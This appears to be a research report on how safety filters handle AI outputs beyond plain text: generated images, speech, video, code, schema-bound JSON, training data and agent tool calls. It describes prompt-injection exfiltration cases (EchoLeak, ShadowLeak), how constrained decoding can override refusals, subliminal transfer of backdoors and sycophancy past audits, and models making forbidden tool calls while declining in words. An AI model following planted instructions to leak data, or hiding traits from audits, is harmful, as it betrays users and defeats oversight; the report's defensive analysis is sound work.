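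Offensive words are relatively easy to handle because the harm is usually in a single word, for which the trainer can write a substitute. Restricted laboratory instructions may contain no forbidden words, so replacing words cannot make them safe, and a toxicity classifier would not flag them even if they were transcribed perfectly. But a few misread letters obscure a long document less than they obscure a single slur, so reading instructions may be easier for a filter than judging whether they are harmful.

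### OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI's safety documents show how its view of this problem changed over eighteen months. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described an image generator that could reliably put text into pictures. OpenAI's earlier generators in the DALL·E series were separate diffusion models, but this one was part of GPT-4o itself and could draw on everything the language model had learned. In the full card, OpenAI (2025) attributes several new risks to this design change. For filtering purposes, a picture could now contain roughly what the chatbot could have written.

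#### The cost of blocking too much

OpenAI built automated tests from the conversations of its red team, the people it asks to attack a system before release. One score measured how often the system avoided an unsafe outcome, and the other measured how often it avoided refusing something it should have allowed. Both are necessary, because a generator that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first measure.

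Over-refusal is a much larger problem when violations are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand would produce a violating picture, and a filter catches 95 percent of these but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. In a million requests, it blocks 950 violating pictures and 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten for every violation. Reducing the false alarms to 0.1 percent would bring the ratio down to about one to one, but the usual way to do that with the same filter is to raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more violations through. This matters a good deal for images because anatomy diagrams, war photographs and chemistry posters all look somewhat like things the policies forbid.

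#### Instant and thinking modes

By April 2026 the generator had two modes. Instant mode draws the picture directly. Thinking mode first reasons about the request and can search the web, so the text in its pictures can include material the model never learned in training. OpenAI tested both modes with prompts it designed to provoke violations of all its policies. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the picture as violating if the consensus was that it broke a policy.

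| Outcome | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0% of all) | 464 (6.7% of all) |
| Picture check caught | 598 (87.3% of violations) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Request check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

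Thinking mode had much lower recall than instant mode, missing one violation in eight compared with about one in 25. The last row is still nearly the same for both because thinking mode produced fewer violations. That row shows the share of all pictures that violate policy and get through, which is the violation rate times the miss rate. This is 0.22 × 0.039 for instant mode and 0.067 × 0.125 for thinking mode, both a little under 0.009.

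OpenAI attributes the lower violation rate to how it trained the thinking model, which tends to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, but it does not explain the fall in recall. One plausible cause is that the model defuses the blatant requests, so the remaining violations come from requests that looked innocent, which should be harder for both checks to catch. Recall fell most for the request check, which fits this explanation. The web search and extra reasoning may also make the finished picture harder to predict from the user's words.

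Recall still matters despite the tie in the last row, because the tie holds only as long as the model's training keeps the violation rate low. If someone found a way around that training and thinking mode produced violations as often as instant mode, the violating pictures that got past the same checks would make up about 2.7 percent of all pictures, three times the current share. With instant mode's recall, thinking mode would have let through only about 0.26 percent.

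OpenAI had to run the thinking-mode prompts more than once to collect enough violations, so the 58 misses may include several pictures from the same prompt. More importantly, the grader is itself a model. If it shares a weakness with the picture check, such as trouble reading a particular script, both will classify a violating picture as safe, and the table will count it as a success. The figures also combine all kinds of violation, so they don't show recall separately for pictures whose harm is in the writing.

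OpenAI came closest to such a figure for biology, where the monitor did about as well on pictures as its live text systems do on text. For this one kind of content, a monitor that can read seems to have closed most of the gap between text and pictures. This also means that any weaknesses of the text systems now probably extend to pictures.

#### Language-model tests with drawn answers

The September 2026 card covers the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. On a new set of hostile prompts, OpenAI found that unsafe pictures got through in 1.09 percent of cases for Sunburst, 1.41 percent for Flare and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The Images 2.0 rate is nearly twice its April figure, probably because the prompts and the scoring had changed. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for tracking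 a model from one card to the next.

This time OpenAI also broke the results down by policy. Assuming every blocked attempt would have produced a violating picture, the safeguards caught more than 99 percent of Sunburst's sexual violations but only about 78 percent of its violations in the category of violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Some of the difference could arise because nudity is visible in the scene, while help with a crime may well appear as writing or a diagram, but OpenAI does not report these separately. The sample was also small. The published percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 7 unsafe pictures from 245 prompts for Sunburst and 6 for Images 2.0.

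The more original part of the card tests the generator's knowledge. In April, OpenAI had reasoned that image models pose no meaningful cybersecurity risk because they cannot write and run code in a way that would let an attack scale. In September it tested both cybersecurity and biology, using the exam in which the model had to draw its answers. A wrong answer can mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it drew the right answer badly. The distinction hardly matters for measuring risk as long as the drawing stays bad, but OpenAI will have to run the test again when the next version writes more clearly.

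Both versions stayed below OpenAI's "High" thresholds, but OpenAI kept the precautions it had adopted for Images 2.0, which it considers appropriate for a model with high biological capability. This is sensible, because the questions came from tests for text and can be answered in text. A picture can also show how to arrange equipment or what a culture should look like, and the experiments on film posters in *Modal Aphasia* suggest that a model may be able to draw things it describes poorly. Expert review of whole pictures, as with the Images 2.0 infographics, assesses this better than an exam does. But experts can review only a limited number of pictures, and their finding that some could help a novice does not show how often the model produces such pictures.

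Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that when a user asks for words to be written in a picture, the meaning of those words can affect the rest of the scene, even if the description of the scene is harmless. They tested a preliminary remedy on the open model FLUX-2-dev, and it weakened that influence while largely preserving the written text.

#### Moving pictures and volume

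Within two months, OpenAI's next release added GIFs, which are short animations made of a sequence of frames (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Each frame can contain anything a still picture can, so a check that looked at only one frame would miss whatever was in the others. OpenAI says the system card for this version covers capabilities, evaluations, safeguards and provenance (ways to establish where a picture came from).

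OpenAI also says people create 4 billion pictures a week with its tools, so small differences in recall matter. If one picture in 10,000 violated policy, a hypothetical rate, there would be 400,000 violations a week. Checks with instant mode's recall would miss about 16,000 of them, and checks with thinking mode's recall about 50,000. OpenAI's test cases are deliberately difficult and probably differ from real violations, so actual recall could be higher or lower.

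### Speech and the transcript

A filter may fail to extract the words from a picture. It can usually extract them from clear speech in a common language, where the greater risk is that it discards everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) concentrated on speech-to-speech use, in which a person talks and the model talks back. According to *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a set of Chinese notes on the card, OpenAI reused its existing text moderation programs on transcripts of what users said and what the model answered.

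Running a text filter on a transcript of generated speech works well when the restricted content is information. A transcript of spoken instructions for making a toxin, for example, preserves nearly all of their useful content. The developer can also keep one policy and one classifier for both media, so improvements to the text filter apply to speech immediately.

According to the same notes, OpenAI adapted its tests by converting existing text questions to audio with a text-to-speech program, playing them to GPT-4o and grading mainly the transcripts of its answers. It graded the audio itself only when the test was about sound, as in tests of voice generation. This is an easy way to check whether the model still refuses spoken versions of requests it refuses in text. But real speakers whisper, interrupt themselves, cry and talk over a television, and a model that behaves well with clean,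 synthetic recordings of written questions may not behave well with them.

#### What the words leave out

A transcript records what the model said but not whose voice it used. If a model tells a grandmother that her grandson needs money, the words may be unremarkable, and the harm comes from using a voice that sounds like his. A transcript also omits tone, which can make "I know where you live" friendly or threatening, or make a neutral sentence sexual. Non-verbal sound is often missing too, so the transcript of a hummed melody, a scream or a gunshot may be empty. Someone could also send data to another machine as a series of tones, as old modems did, and the transcript would contain no words for a text filter to check.

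These losses matter more in some of the three situations that the report began with than in others. A user who wants weapons instructions gains little from tone or humming, because the instructions have to be in words at some point. In impersonation and harassment, the voice may cause most of the harm. Machines could signal to each other through any property of the sound that the receiver can measure, and a filter that works on transcripts covers only the words.

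OpenAI recognised some of this at the time and evaluated GPT-4o for unauthorised voice generation, speaker identification and reproduction of copyrighted content, as well as ordinary disallowed speech. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) reported that the assistant sometimes behaved erratically in testing, including by imitating the user's voice.

The remedy was a second filter that checks the voice. ConductAtlas' *GPT-4o System Card*, a machine-written summary of the document, describes a preset list of approved voices and a classifier that enforces the list on the audio as the model produces it. This classifier has a much easier task than a content filter because it only has to decide whether a voice is one of the few the developer chose, not whether it is harmful or whom it resembles. Any voice not on the list counts as a violation. Like Lampson's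 restricted bills, the classifier limits the form of the output, and users lose little in this case.

An approved voice can still deliver a threatening line or an unwelcome sound, so the transcript filter and the voice classifier together do not check all of the audio. There is little reason to expect general-purpose audio filters to fill this gap yet, since *OmniGuard* scored low on audio even when its training included sound.

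### Filtering a live conversation

OpenAI's current voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, listen and speak at the same time, which makes their output harder to filter. OpenAI can hold a finished picture for a moment while the monitor examines it. Holding each spoken sentence for as long would stop the conversation from feeling live, so the check has to run while the user is already listening.

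People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. If a check takes three seconds to detect a violation, the listener has heard seven or eight words by the time the voice stops. That is enough for an insult or a short password, but only a fragment of a laboratory procedure. A late check is therefore tolerable for long instructions, as long as the system ends the conversation and the user can't get the rest in further calls.

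OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that check what the user says and what the model produces during the conversation. When the system finds something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help as text. In more serious cases it ends the call. For biological and chemical topics, OpenAI also has automated monitors that can end a call or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it, and it takes action against some accounts. OpenAI does not specify whether the live checks analyse a transcript, the sound or both. It describes them as on a par with its text safeguards, with additions for voice, but does not report their recall or delay.

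#### Delegated answers

GPT-Live voice models can pass difficult work to OpenAI's much stronger flagship models and speak the result. OpenAI says the flagship model's safeguards apply to that work. If the flagship model returns its answer as text, its usual filters can check the text before the voice model speaks it, which avoids the difficulty of filtering audio. That difficulty remains for everything the voice model says by itself.

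OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that neither voice model could plausibly count as "High" in any risk category the company tracks when working without delegation. For cybersecurity, one reason it gives is that the models cannot run code and have little access to tools of their own. OpenAI has committed to reassessing the safeguards before it adds any tools, and an audit at each release could check whether it has done so.

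#### Tests with real voices

The tests no longer rely on old questions read aloud. For one set, OpenAI chose recordings that its previous voice models had handled badly, all from users who had agreed to share them. It transcribed the audio, generated the new model's response and judged whether that response was safe. For a second set, it wrote prompts based on its safety policies, including rare and borderline cases, and converted them into speech.

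The new models generally did as well as their predecessors or better. On the recordings, GPT-Live-1 fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, the tendency of a user to lean on the model as a close companion, and the mini version fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. Neither change was statistically significant. There were no declines on the synthetic prompts, but OpenAI warns against reading too much into that result, because real users are more ambiguous and persistent and talk for longer, which can lead to subtler failures. These tests measure the model's behaviour, so they help to estimate w for speech, but they do not measure f, the share of violations that the live checks would catch.

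Some voice-specific problems can be found only by listening. Red-teamers working in several languages tested how the models handled childlike voices, impersonation, requests to identify a speaker, and distorted audio. They tested without the system-level checks, and began before the models had any safety training, so that OpenAI could see what the training contributed. Sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work. The models already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, a marked change from the GPT-4o tests two years earlier. The later rounds convinced OpenAI that its fixes were robust, though the card gives no failure rate. OpenAI has since listed a separate card for an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1.

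#### Watermarks

Watermarking is a further safeguard against impersonation, and it works after the audio has left the system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that supported audio from its voice models has carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark, since 31 July 2026, and that a public tool can detect it. OpenAI also puts SynthID in its pictures. In Millen's terms this is information hiding, with the developer as the sender. A watermark can expose a fake recording of a politician, but it does nothing about a spoken recipe, which is just as useful to a listener who knows that a machine produced it.

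### Video with sound

Video generators can combine all these forms in one clip, with a scene, written text, speech in a particular voice, and music or noise. In 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, and relied partly on limiting who could use it and what they could put into it. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes an initial release by invitation, a ban on video uploads, restrictions on uploading photorealistic pictures of people, and especially strict moderation of content involving minors. Upload limits make it harder to produce a fake video of a particular person, but they have little effect on what a user can have a character say or write on a blackboard.

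The obvious filter for a video clip with sound can miss harmful content even if each of its parts works well, because it checks the frames, any writing (through OCR) and the transcript separately. The text classifiers in ToxicBench failed on "yellow fever" for the same reason. For example, a calm voice can read out an innocent list of quantities while the picture shows what to do with them, and separate checks would pass both. To catch the combination, a filter has to process sound and picture together, in order and over the whole clip, which takes far more computing than checking a single image.

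## Code, structured data and agent actions

When an AI writes a program, data file or tool call, a machine will draw, run, store or send the text, so what finally reaches a person can be quite different from what a filter checked. These outputs look easier to filter than video because they are all text, and a filter built for chat can process every character.

### Source code and what it displays

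A language model can draw without an image generator. An SVG file, a common kind of vector graphic, is a written list of shapes, positions and colours that a browser draws as a picture. *SVG-Score* (2026) describes several systems that treat this list as ordinary text and write it directly from a caption. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code with visual results, also covers computer-aided design files and diagram languages such as TikZ and Graphviz. A picture filter connected only to the image generator will never receive these drawings.

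How much of the output can be read from the source varies a lot. The source of a simple web page usually contains the words visitors will see in readable form, so a text filter may do nearly as well on it as on prose. In a drawing, the letters may be stored only as outlines, and an arrow from one piece of equipment to another is a pair of coordinates. A patient reader could work out the picture from these numbers, but in practice people open the file to see it. In a program, the text may not exist until the program computes it.

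In the earlier product, r is close to 1 for SVG, because every browser can display it. The model's skill, w, is improving but uneven. *VectorGym* (2026) compared leading models at drawing from sketches and captions, editing drawings and describing them. It found large gaps between the models, and Gemini 3 Pro did best overall.

Developers don't always consider SVG drawings a safety matter. *VFIG* (2026) presents a model that converts figures into SVG. Its safety statement concludes that standard licensing is enough, since the model does not produce natural images or faces. That seems reasonable for a tool built on figures from scientific papers, but it would be wrong as a general rule, because a picture can do harm without being realistic.

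*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines functional visual harm as harm from what a picture enables, not only from what it depicts. Its 669 test prompts ask for diagrams, interfaces and records that could guide a dangerous action or support a deception. Image generators that may refuse overtly harmful scenes still produced these pictures, which scored high on usability for the harmful purpose. Existing safety detectors gave only limited coverage. The tests used image generators, not models writing code, but code is well suited to drawing diagrams, interfaces and records.

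#### Fake and manipulative web pages

The source code of a fake bank login page contains a logo, two boxes and a button, just like that of the real page. The fake is harmful because it uses the bank's name and sends the password to someone else. Lovable's AI tool builds and hosts websites from a written description. In April 2025, researchers at the security company Proofpoint easily used it to make sites impersonating major enterprises and met no guardrails, according to Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing*.

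Lovable later took down a group of hundreds of password-stealing domains within a week. Proofpoint reports that, according to the company, two further measures from July 2025 check users' prompts in real time to stop them creating malicious sites and scan published projects every day. Lovable therefore inspects both the request and the result, much as OpenAI does for pictures. A daily scan can still leave a phishing page up for most of a day, which may be long enough for a mass email to cause harm.

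Layout alone can also manipulate users. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about a thousand online-shop components written by language models. Compared with components designed by people, they relied less on social pressure and more often used interface interference, which steers the user's choice through the design, and forced action, which makes the user do something unwanted to continue. In the source code, a tiny "decline" button next to a huge "accept" button appears only as two size values. Deceptive intentions are not always obvious from the rendered page either, but the study found that asking the model to explain its design decisions could reveal them.

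#### What the filter has to inspect

If a person will look at the output, the filter has to inspect the rendered result, because that is what the person will see. This is enough for a plain drawing with no scripts or externally loaded parts, because it looks the same every time. The developer can render the drawing and pass the result to an image filter.

A web page or program is harder to check because one rendering shows only one state. The page may change after a click, on a different screen or on another day. Only the source contains all of these states, and by Rice's theorem no filter can work them all out for every program. The realistic option is to render the states that users are most likely to reach and to read the source for signs of others. There seems to be no published measurement of how well safety filters do on rendered model-written code, so f for this route is unknown.

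Rendering also fixes only one of two possible faults. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) examined the internal activity of content guards, which are models that classify requests as safe or unsafe, while they processed encoded text. Sometimes a guard never recovered the meaning. Other times the meaning was present in its internal activity, but the guard still returned "safe". The guards almost never blocked a request merely because it looked encoded. Rendering or decoding might fix the first fault, but more training on verdicts can't, because the guard has not recovered the content. The second fault needs better judgment about what is harmful, and the weak detectors in *FVH-Bench* suggest that this judgment is missing for diagrams even when the picture is visible.

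### Answers that have to fit a schema

Software that uses a model's answers needs them in a predictable format, often JSON, which is text made up of named fields and their values. The customer writes a schema, which lists the fields and what each may contain, and the service makes the answer conform to it. OpenAI began offering this in August 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). Google and Anthropic also offer it (*ExtractBench*, 2026).

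#### How a schema limits the model's choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how constrained decoding intervenes at this point. A separate program checks, for each token, whether adding it could still lead to a valid document. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, and the model samples from what is left. If pⱼ is the original probability of token j, and mⱼ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

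p′ⱼ = mⱼpⱼ / Σₖ mₖpₖ

where the sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is about to refuse. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to a word that begins an apology and 0.01 to the opening brace of a JSON document. If the schema permits only the brace, the brace's new probability is 0.01 / 0.01, or 1, so the model's preference for refusing has no effect on this step. The model may still refuse later if the schema includes a free-text field, where it can write that it won't help, but it can't if the only field is a choice between "yes" and "no".

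*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls. While a schema's grammar is active, the model cannot produce any sequence outside it, including the markers that begin a call. The grammar does not distinguish formatting mistakes from refusals, so it excludes both.

#### Keeping a way to refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow refusals to depart from the customer's schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that the service returns a refusal in a separate field that the customer's program can detect. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response is labeled as a refusal and may not parse.

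These exceptions protect refusals only on services that implement them. Anyone can run an open model with software such as vLLM or SGLang, both of which include grammar engines. Whether the model can still refuse then depends on the schema and the operator's setup.

A model that can refuse may also do so less often when told to fill in a form. The closest evidence is about accuracy, not safety. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) studies models that choose which tool to call, and observes that declining is half of the job, because the model must call nothing when no tool fits. It cites earlier work which found that the prompt, not the decoder, caused most of the accuracy loss from format constraints, but notes that work's warning against extending the result to tool calls.

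To separate the causes, *Repair, Not Improvement* gives the model the same prompt in three conditions. In the first, the model has 256 tokens to explain its answer. In the second, it must stop after the first line, and in the third, the decoder forces that line to be an item from a list. Comparing only the first and third would attribute to the forced choice an effect that may come from having less room to answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) uses a similar control, testing each format with and without enforcement. Researchers could run the same comparisons on harmful requests. If most of the effect on refusals also came from the prompt, an escape route in the decoder would not fully restore refusals.

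OpenAI also warns that its models always try to follow the schema, so they may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. It advises customers to tell the model what to return in such cases. *ExtractBench* reports that forcing a format can reduce accuracy, and suggests that enforcing a complex schema at every token leaves "no room for graceful degradation".

#### Where the content sits

A text filter can read a long free-text field once it has been extracted. Short values are harder to filter because their meaning can depend on the field name. In a medical record, for example, "true" means that the patient has diabetes if the field is named "has_diabetes". A filter that reads only the values will miss the diagnosis. One that reads the whole document will see the field name, but the customer wrote that name, so the answer can look like the request repeated with a harmless word added.

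The developer also writes the list of permitted values, and the model's choice among them can convey information. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 such values in a schema, so a single choice can convey almost ten bits. The schema itself can also hold a lot of text, since its names and permitted values can total 120,000 characters. A filter on the user's messages checks this text only if the developer has included it in the filter's input.

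Anthropic treats schemas differently from the messages around them, according to its instructions for health data. It compiles each schema into a grammar and caches it separately for up to 24 hours after its last use. The cached copy does not get the same protections for health information as prompts and responses, so Anthropic tells customers to keep patients' information out of field names, permitted values and text patterns. This rule is about privacy and does not concern Anthropic's safety classifiers, but a filter designer could easily overlook the schema for the same reason, which is that it looks like a setting rather than content.

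Different parts of one response can also follow different rules. Anthropic's grammar applies to the model's direct answer, but not to its tool calls, the results of those calls or its thinking. Customers can enforce a schema on tool calls through a separate setting. OpenAI's guide shows that customers can describe a web page as structured data, with buttons, forms and labels as nested fields. A filter would then have to extract the fields, rebuild the page and check the result.

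A schema can also make filtering easier, because a field that accepts only a date has little room for restricted content. Lampson's standard form for bills uses the same idea. The benefit depends on which limits a service supports. Anthropic's schemas have no direct setting for the maximum length of a text field or the range of a number, though a pattern can restrict which characters a field accepts. Customers who want a tight limit may have to check the answer themselves after it arrives.

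### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can pick up another model's traits from training data that has no apparent connection to those traits, even a list of numbers with no field names. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal. To test the student, they used 50 prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal, 100 times each. Before this training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B named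 the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on answers from a teacher told to love wolves, it did so in 50.4 percent when trained and tested with its default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and in 97.9 percent with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT.

No filter that looks for meaning would block these lists of numbers, because each one is ordinary. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard audits of training data would miss the signal.

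#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by assuming that teacher and student begin as the same model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the mathematics for a simple case. Let Δ be the change that the teacher's training made to its weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. Training the student to copy the teacher's outputs first moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

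Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step either moves it towards the teacher or is neutral. This holds whatever the outputs are about, which is why a student that copies the teacher's numbers can also copy its fondness for wolves. The guarantee no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ.

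In a small experiment that Madl takes from Cloud and colleagues, a teacher network and a student network start from the same random weights. Each has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some spare outputs that do nothing. The teacher trains on the digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs when both receive random noise. It then recognises digits well above chance, although its training included no digits.

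The results for language models are less clear. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that share only parts of their history. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more than every control did, and those students' median gain in probability.

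| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
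| OLMo: different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares were far above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point. But it was much stronger when teacher and student were copies of the same finished model. In the OLMo family, sharing only the initial random weights gave no more transfer than sharing neither those weights nor the training text. In practice, sharing the whole pretrained model therefore seems to matter more than sharing the initial weights.

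Tang and colleagues also looked for the feature of the numbers that carried the preference. They counted how often the teacher used each number as the first in a list, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these random lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect. In four OLMo models they kept only 5 to 36 percent, so the order or the context must have carried much of the signal in those models.

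#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too unstable to be a dependable channel. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of changing the whole model. The effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the full model. It also depended on the system prompt. The wolf result fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent when they left out the prompt used in training.

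The claim about full training may not hold generally, because Tang and colleagues found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. The two groups used different models and settings, which may explain why their results differ. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, using LoRA. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to learned capabilities and backdoors, behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears.

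#### Filtering the training data

Removing a forbidden word from what a student model copies does not reliably remove the trait. Madl trained student models to copy a teacher model's word probabilities, leaving out the name of a company the teacher favoured. The students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, because they learned the preference through related words. An auditor could detect and correct this after training. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, also transferred, at about 63 percent of its strength in the teacher, but four kinds of audit missed it.

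Other checks have had mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe found that the updates a model would make while learning from such data correlate with the teacher's trait, which could be useful for auditing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing a behaviour back to individual training examples is not a reliable way to filter it out.

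A person who reads the numbers learns nothing from them, so subliminal learning is irrelevant to misuse. It is closest to signalling, although neither model has to intend anything. The channel is very slow because the receiver has to train on the output, usually on thousands of examples, to acquire a single preference. It is still a concern for companies that train new models on text from old ones, but an output filter is a poor place to stop it. A company can learn more from its records of which model produced the data, and whether the student is a copy of that model, than from the numbers.

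### Agents and where their outputs go

An agent's outputs include messages, links, files, tool calls and requests to other computers. A content filter checks an output's content, but for an agent the destination can matter more. For example, a summary of someone's private mail may be a good answer to the mail's owner, but sending it to a stranger would be a leak.

#### Checking tool calls

Tool calls are structured data, so software can check some of them against fixed rules. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such rules for tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. A rule could flag a missing approval number, for example, or an outside recipient who was not on the approved list. The rules also flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model. That rate is tolerable in an experiment but could annoy people in an office where an agent makes thousands of calls a day.

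In the ordinary tool condition, the five models called a tool on 11 to 59 percent of harmful requests, and 73 to 100 percent of those calls were unsafe. A model can therefore look safe because it rarely calls a tool. Command R 7B called one on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls broke a rule.

Safety reminders helped some models much more than others. Among requests that Gemma 3 27B refused in chat, unsafe calls fell from 25 percent with a neutral instruction to 3 percent with a safety reminder. For Mistral-7B, they fell only from 25 to 23 percent.

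Sometimes a model makes a forbidden tool call and then declines the request in words. Nawal and colleagues report this pattern at a rate of 33.6 percent across seven open models. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such cases under safety instructions, and they consider about three quarters of them hard to explain as exploration because each involved only a single forbidden call.

#### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. Because of the flaw, called EchoLeak, displaying an answer could send data out.

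To display a picture from the web, a program must request it from the server at the picture's address. Whoever runs that server can read the address in the request. If the address contains private information, the program sends them that information when it tries to show the picture. The reader may notice only a missing image, or nothing.

In the researchers' demonstration, an attacker sent the victim an email containing planted instructions. Copilot read the email while answering an unrelated question, followed the instructions and retrieved other data it had permission to see. It then included an image URL containing this data in its answer. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the program displaying the answer, such as Outlook or Teams, fetched the URL automatically, without the victim clicking anything.

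The attack got past all of Copilot's defences, which included a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that allowed requests only to approved addresses. The last defence failed because it covered only the first address contacted, and an approved Microsoft service would then fetch data from elsewhere on Copilot's behalf. Lampson's weaker rule allowed a confined program to call a trusted program, but that works only if the trusted program doesn't pass on what it receives.

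Microsoft fixed the flaw in the hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both assessed that an attacker could exploit it over a network with no privileges and no action by the victim.

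The automatic fetch was the main difference from an earlier Copilot flaw, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how the planted instructions in that earlier case put private data into a link, which the user had to click. Amazon had a similar problem with its assistant Amazon Q for Business and responded by not displaying links at all. This fix removes useful links to sources, but it closes this route for leaking data without the need to judge each link.

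ShadowLeak, a related flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and send it out by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so monitoring in the user's browser or on a company network could miss it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

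#### Restrictions on the ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the month after the EchoLeak disclosure. The agent could browse the web, run programs in a terminal (a text window for giving a computer commands) and read a user's connected accounts. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI limited the ways the agent could send data out.

The terminal had the tightest limits. At launch it could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data. This stops the agent from uploading a file in the ordinary way, but the address of a GET request can still carry data out, and EchoLeak also relied on a request to fetch an image. The protection therefore depends on controlling where the requests may go. The card gives examples of the permitted datasets but does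 not identify the servers the images could come from.

OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that planted instructions could not extract information stored from earlier conversations, though it said it might revisit the decision. This resembles Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep nothing between calls. OpenAI also blocked some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity and ran automated monitors for planted instructions.

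The browser had to remain more open because a browsing agent needs to visit websites, so OpenAI relied more on the user to supervise the agent there. The agent asked for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI's tests indicate why it wanted these extra layers. They measured the model's behaviour alone, without the monitors and other safeguards.

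| Test of the model alone | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Did not fetch and leak data from elsewhere | 67% | 75% |

The new agent was generally better at ignoring irrelevant instructions than Operator, OpenAI's previous browsing agent, but slightly worse on both tests of data leaks. In the hardest test, the attack succeeded about one time in three. OpenAI has reported much higher resistance for later models, though on different tests.

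Confirmations can catch many of these failures. The agent asked for confirmation in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. In tests on sending high-stakes messages, changing document permissions and making payments, it asked at least 99.9 percent of the time. If the two safeguards failed independently, a leak would get past both in about 3 percent of attempts in the hardest test (0.33 × 0.09).

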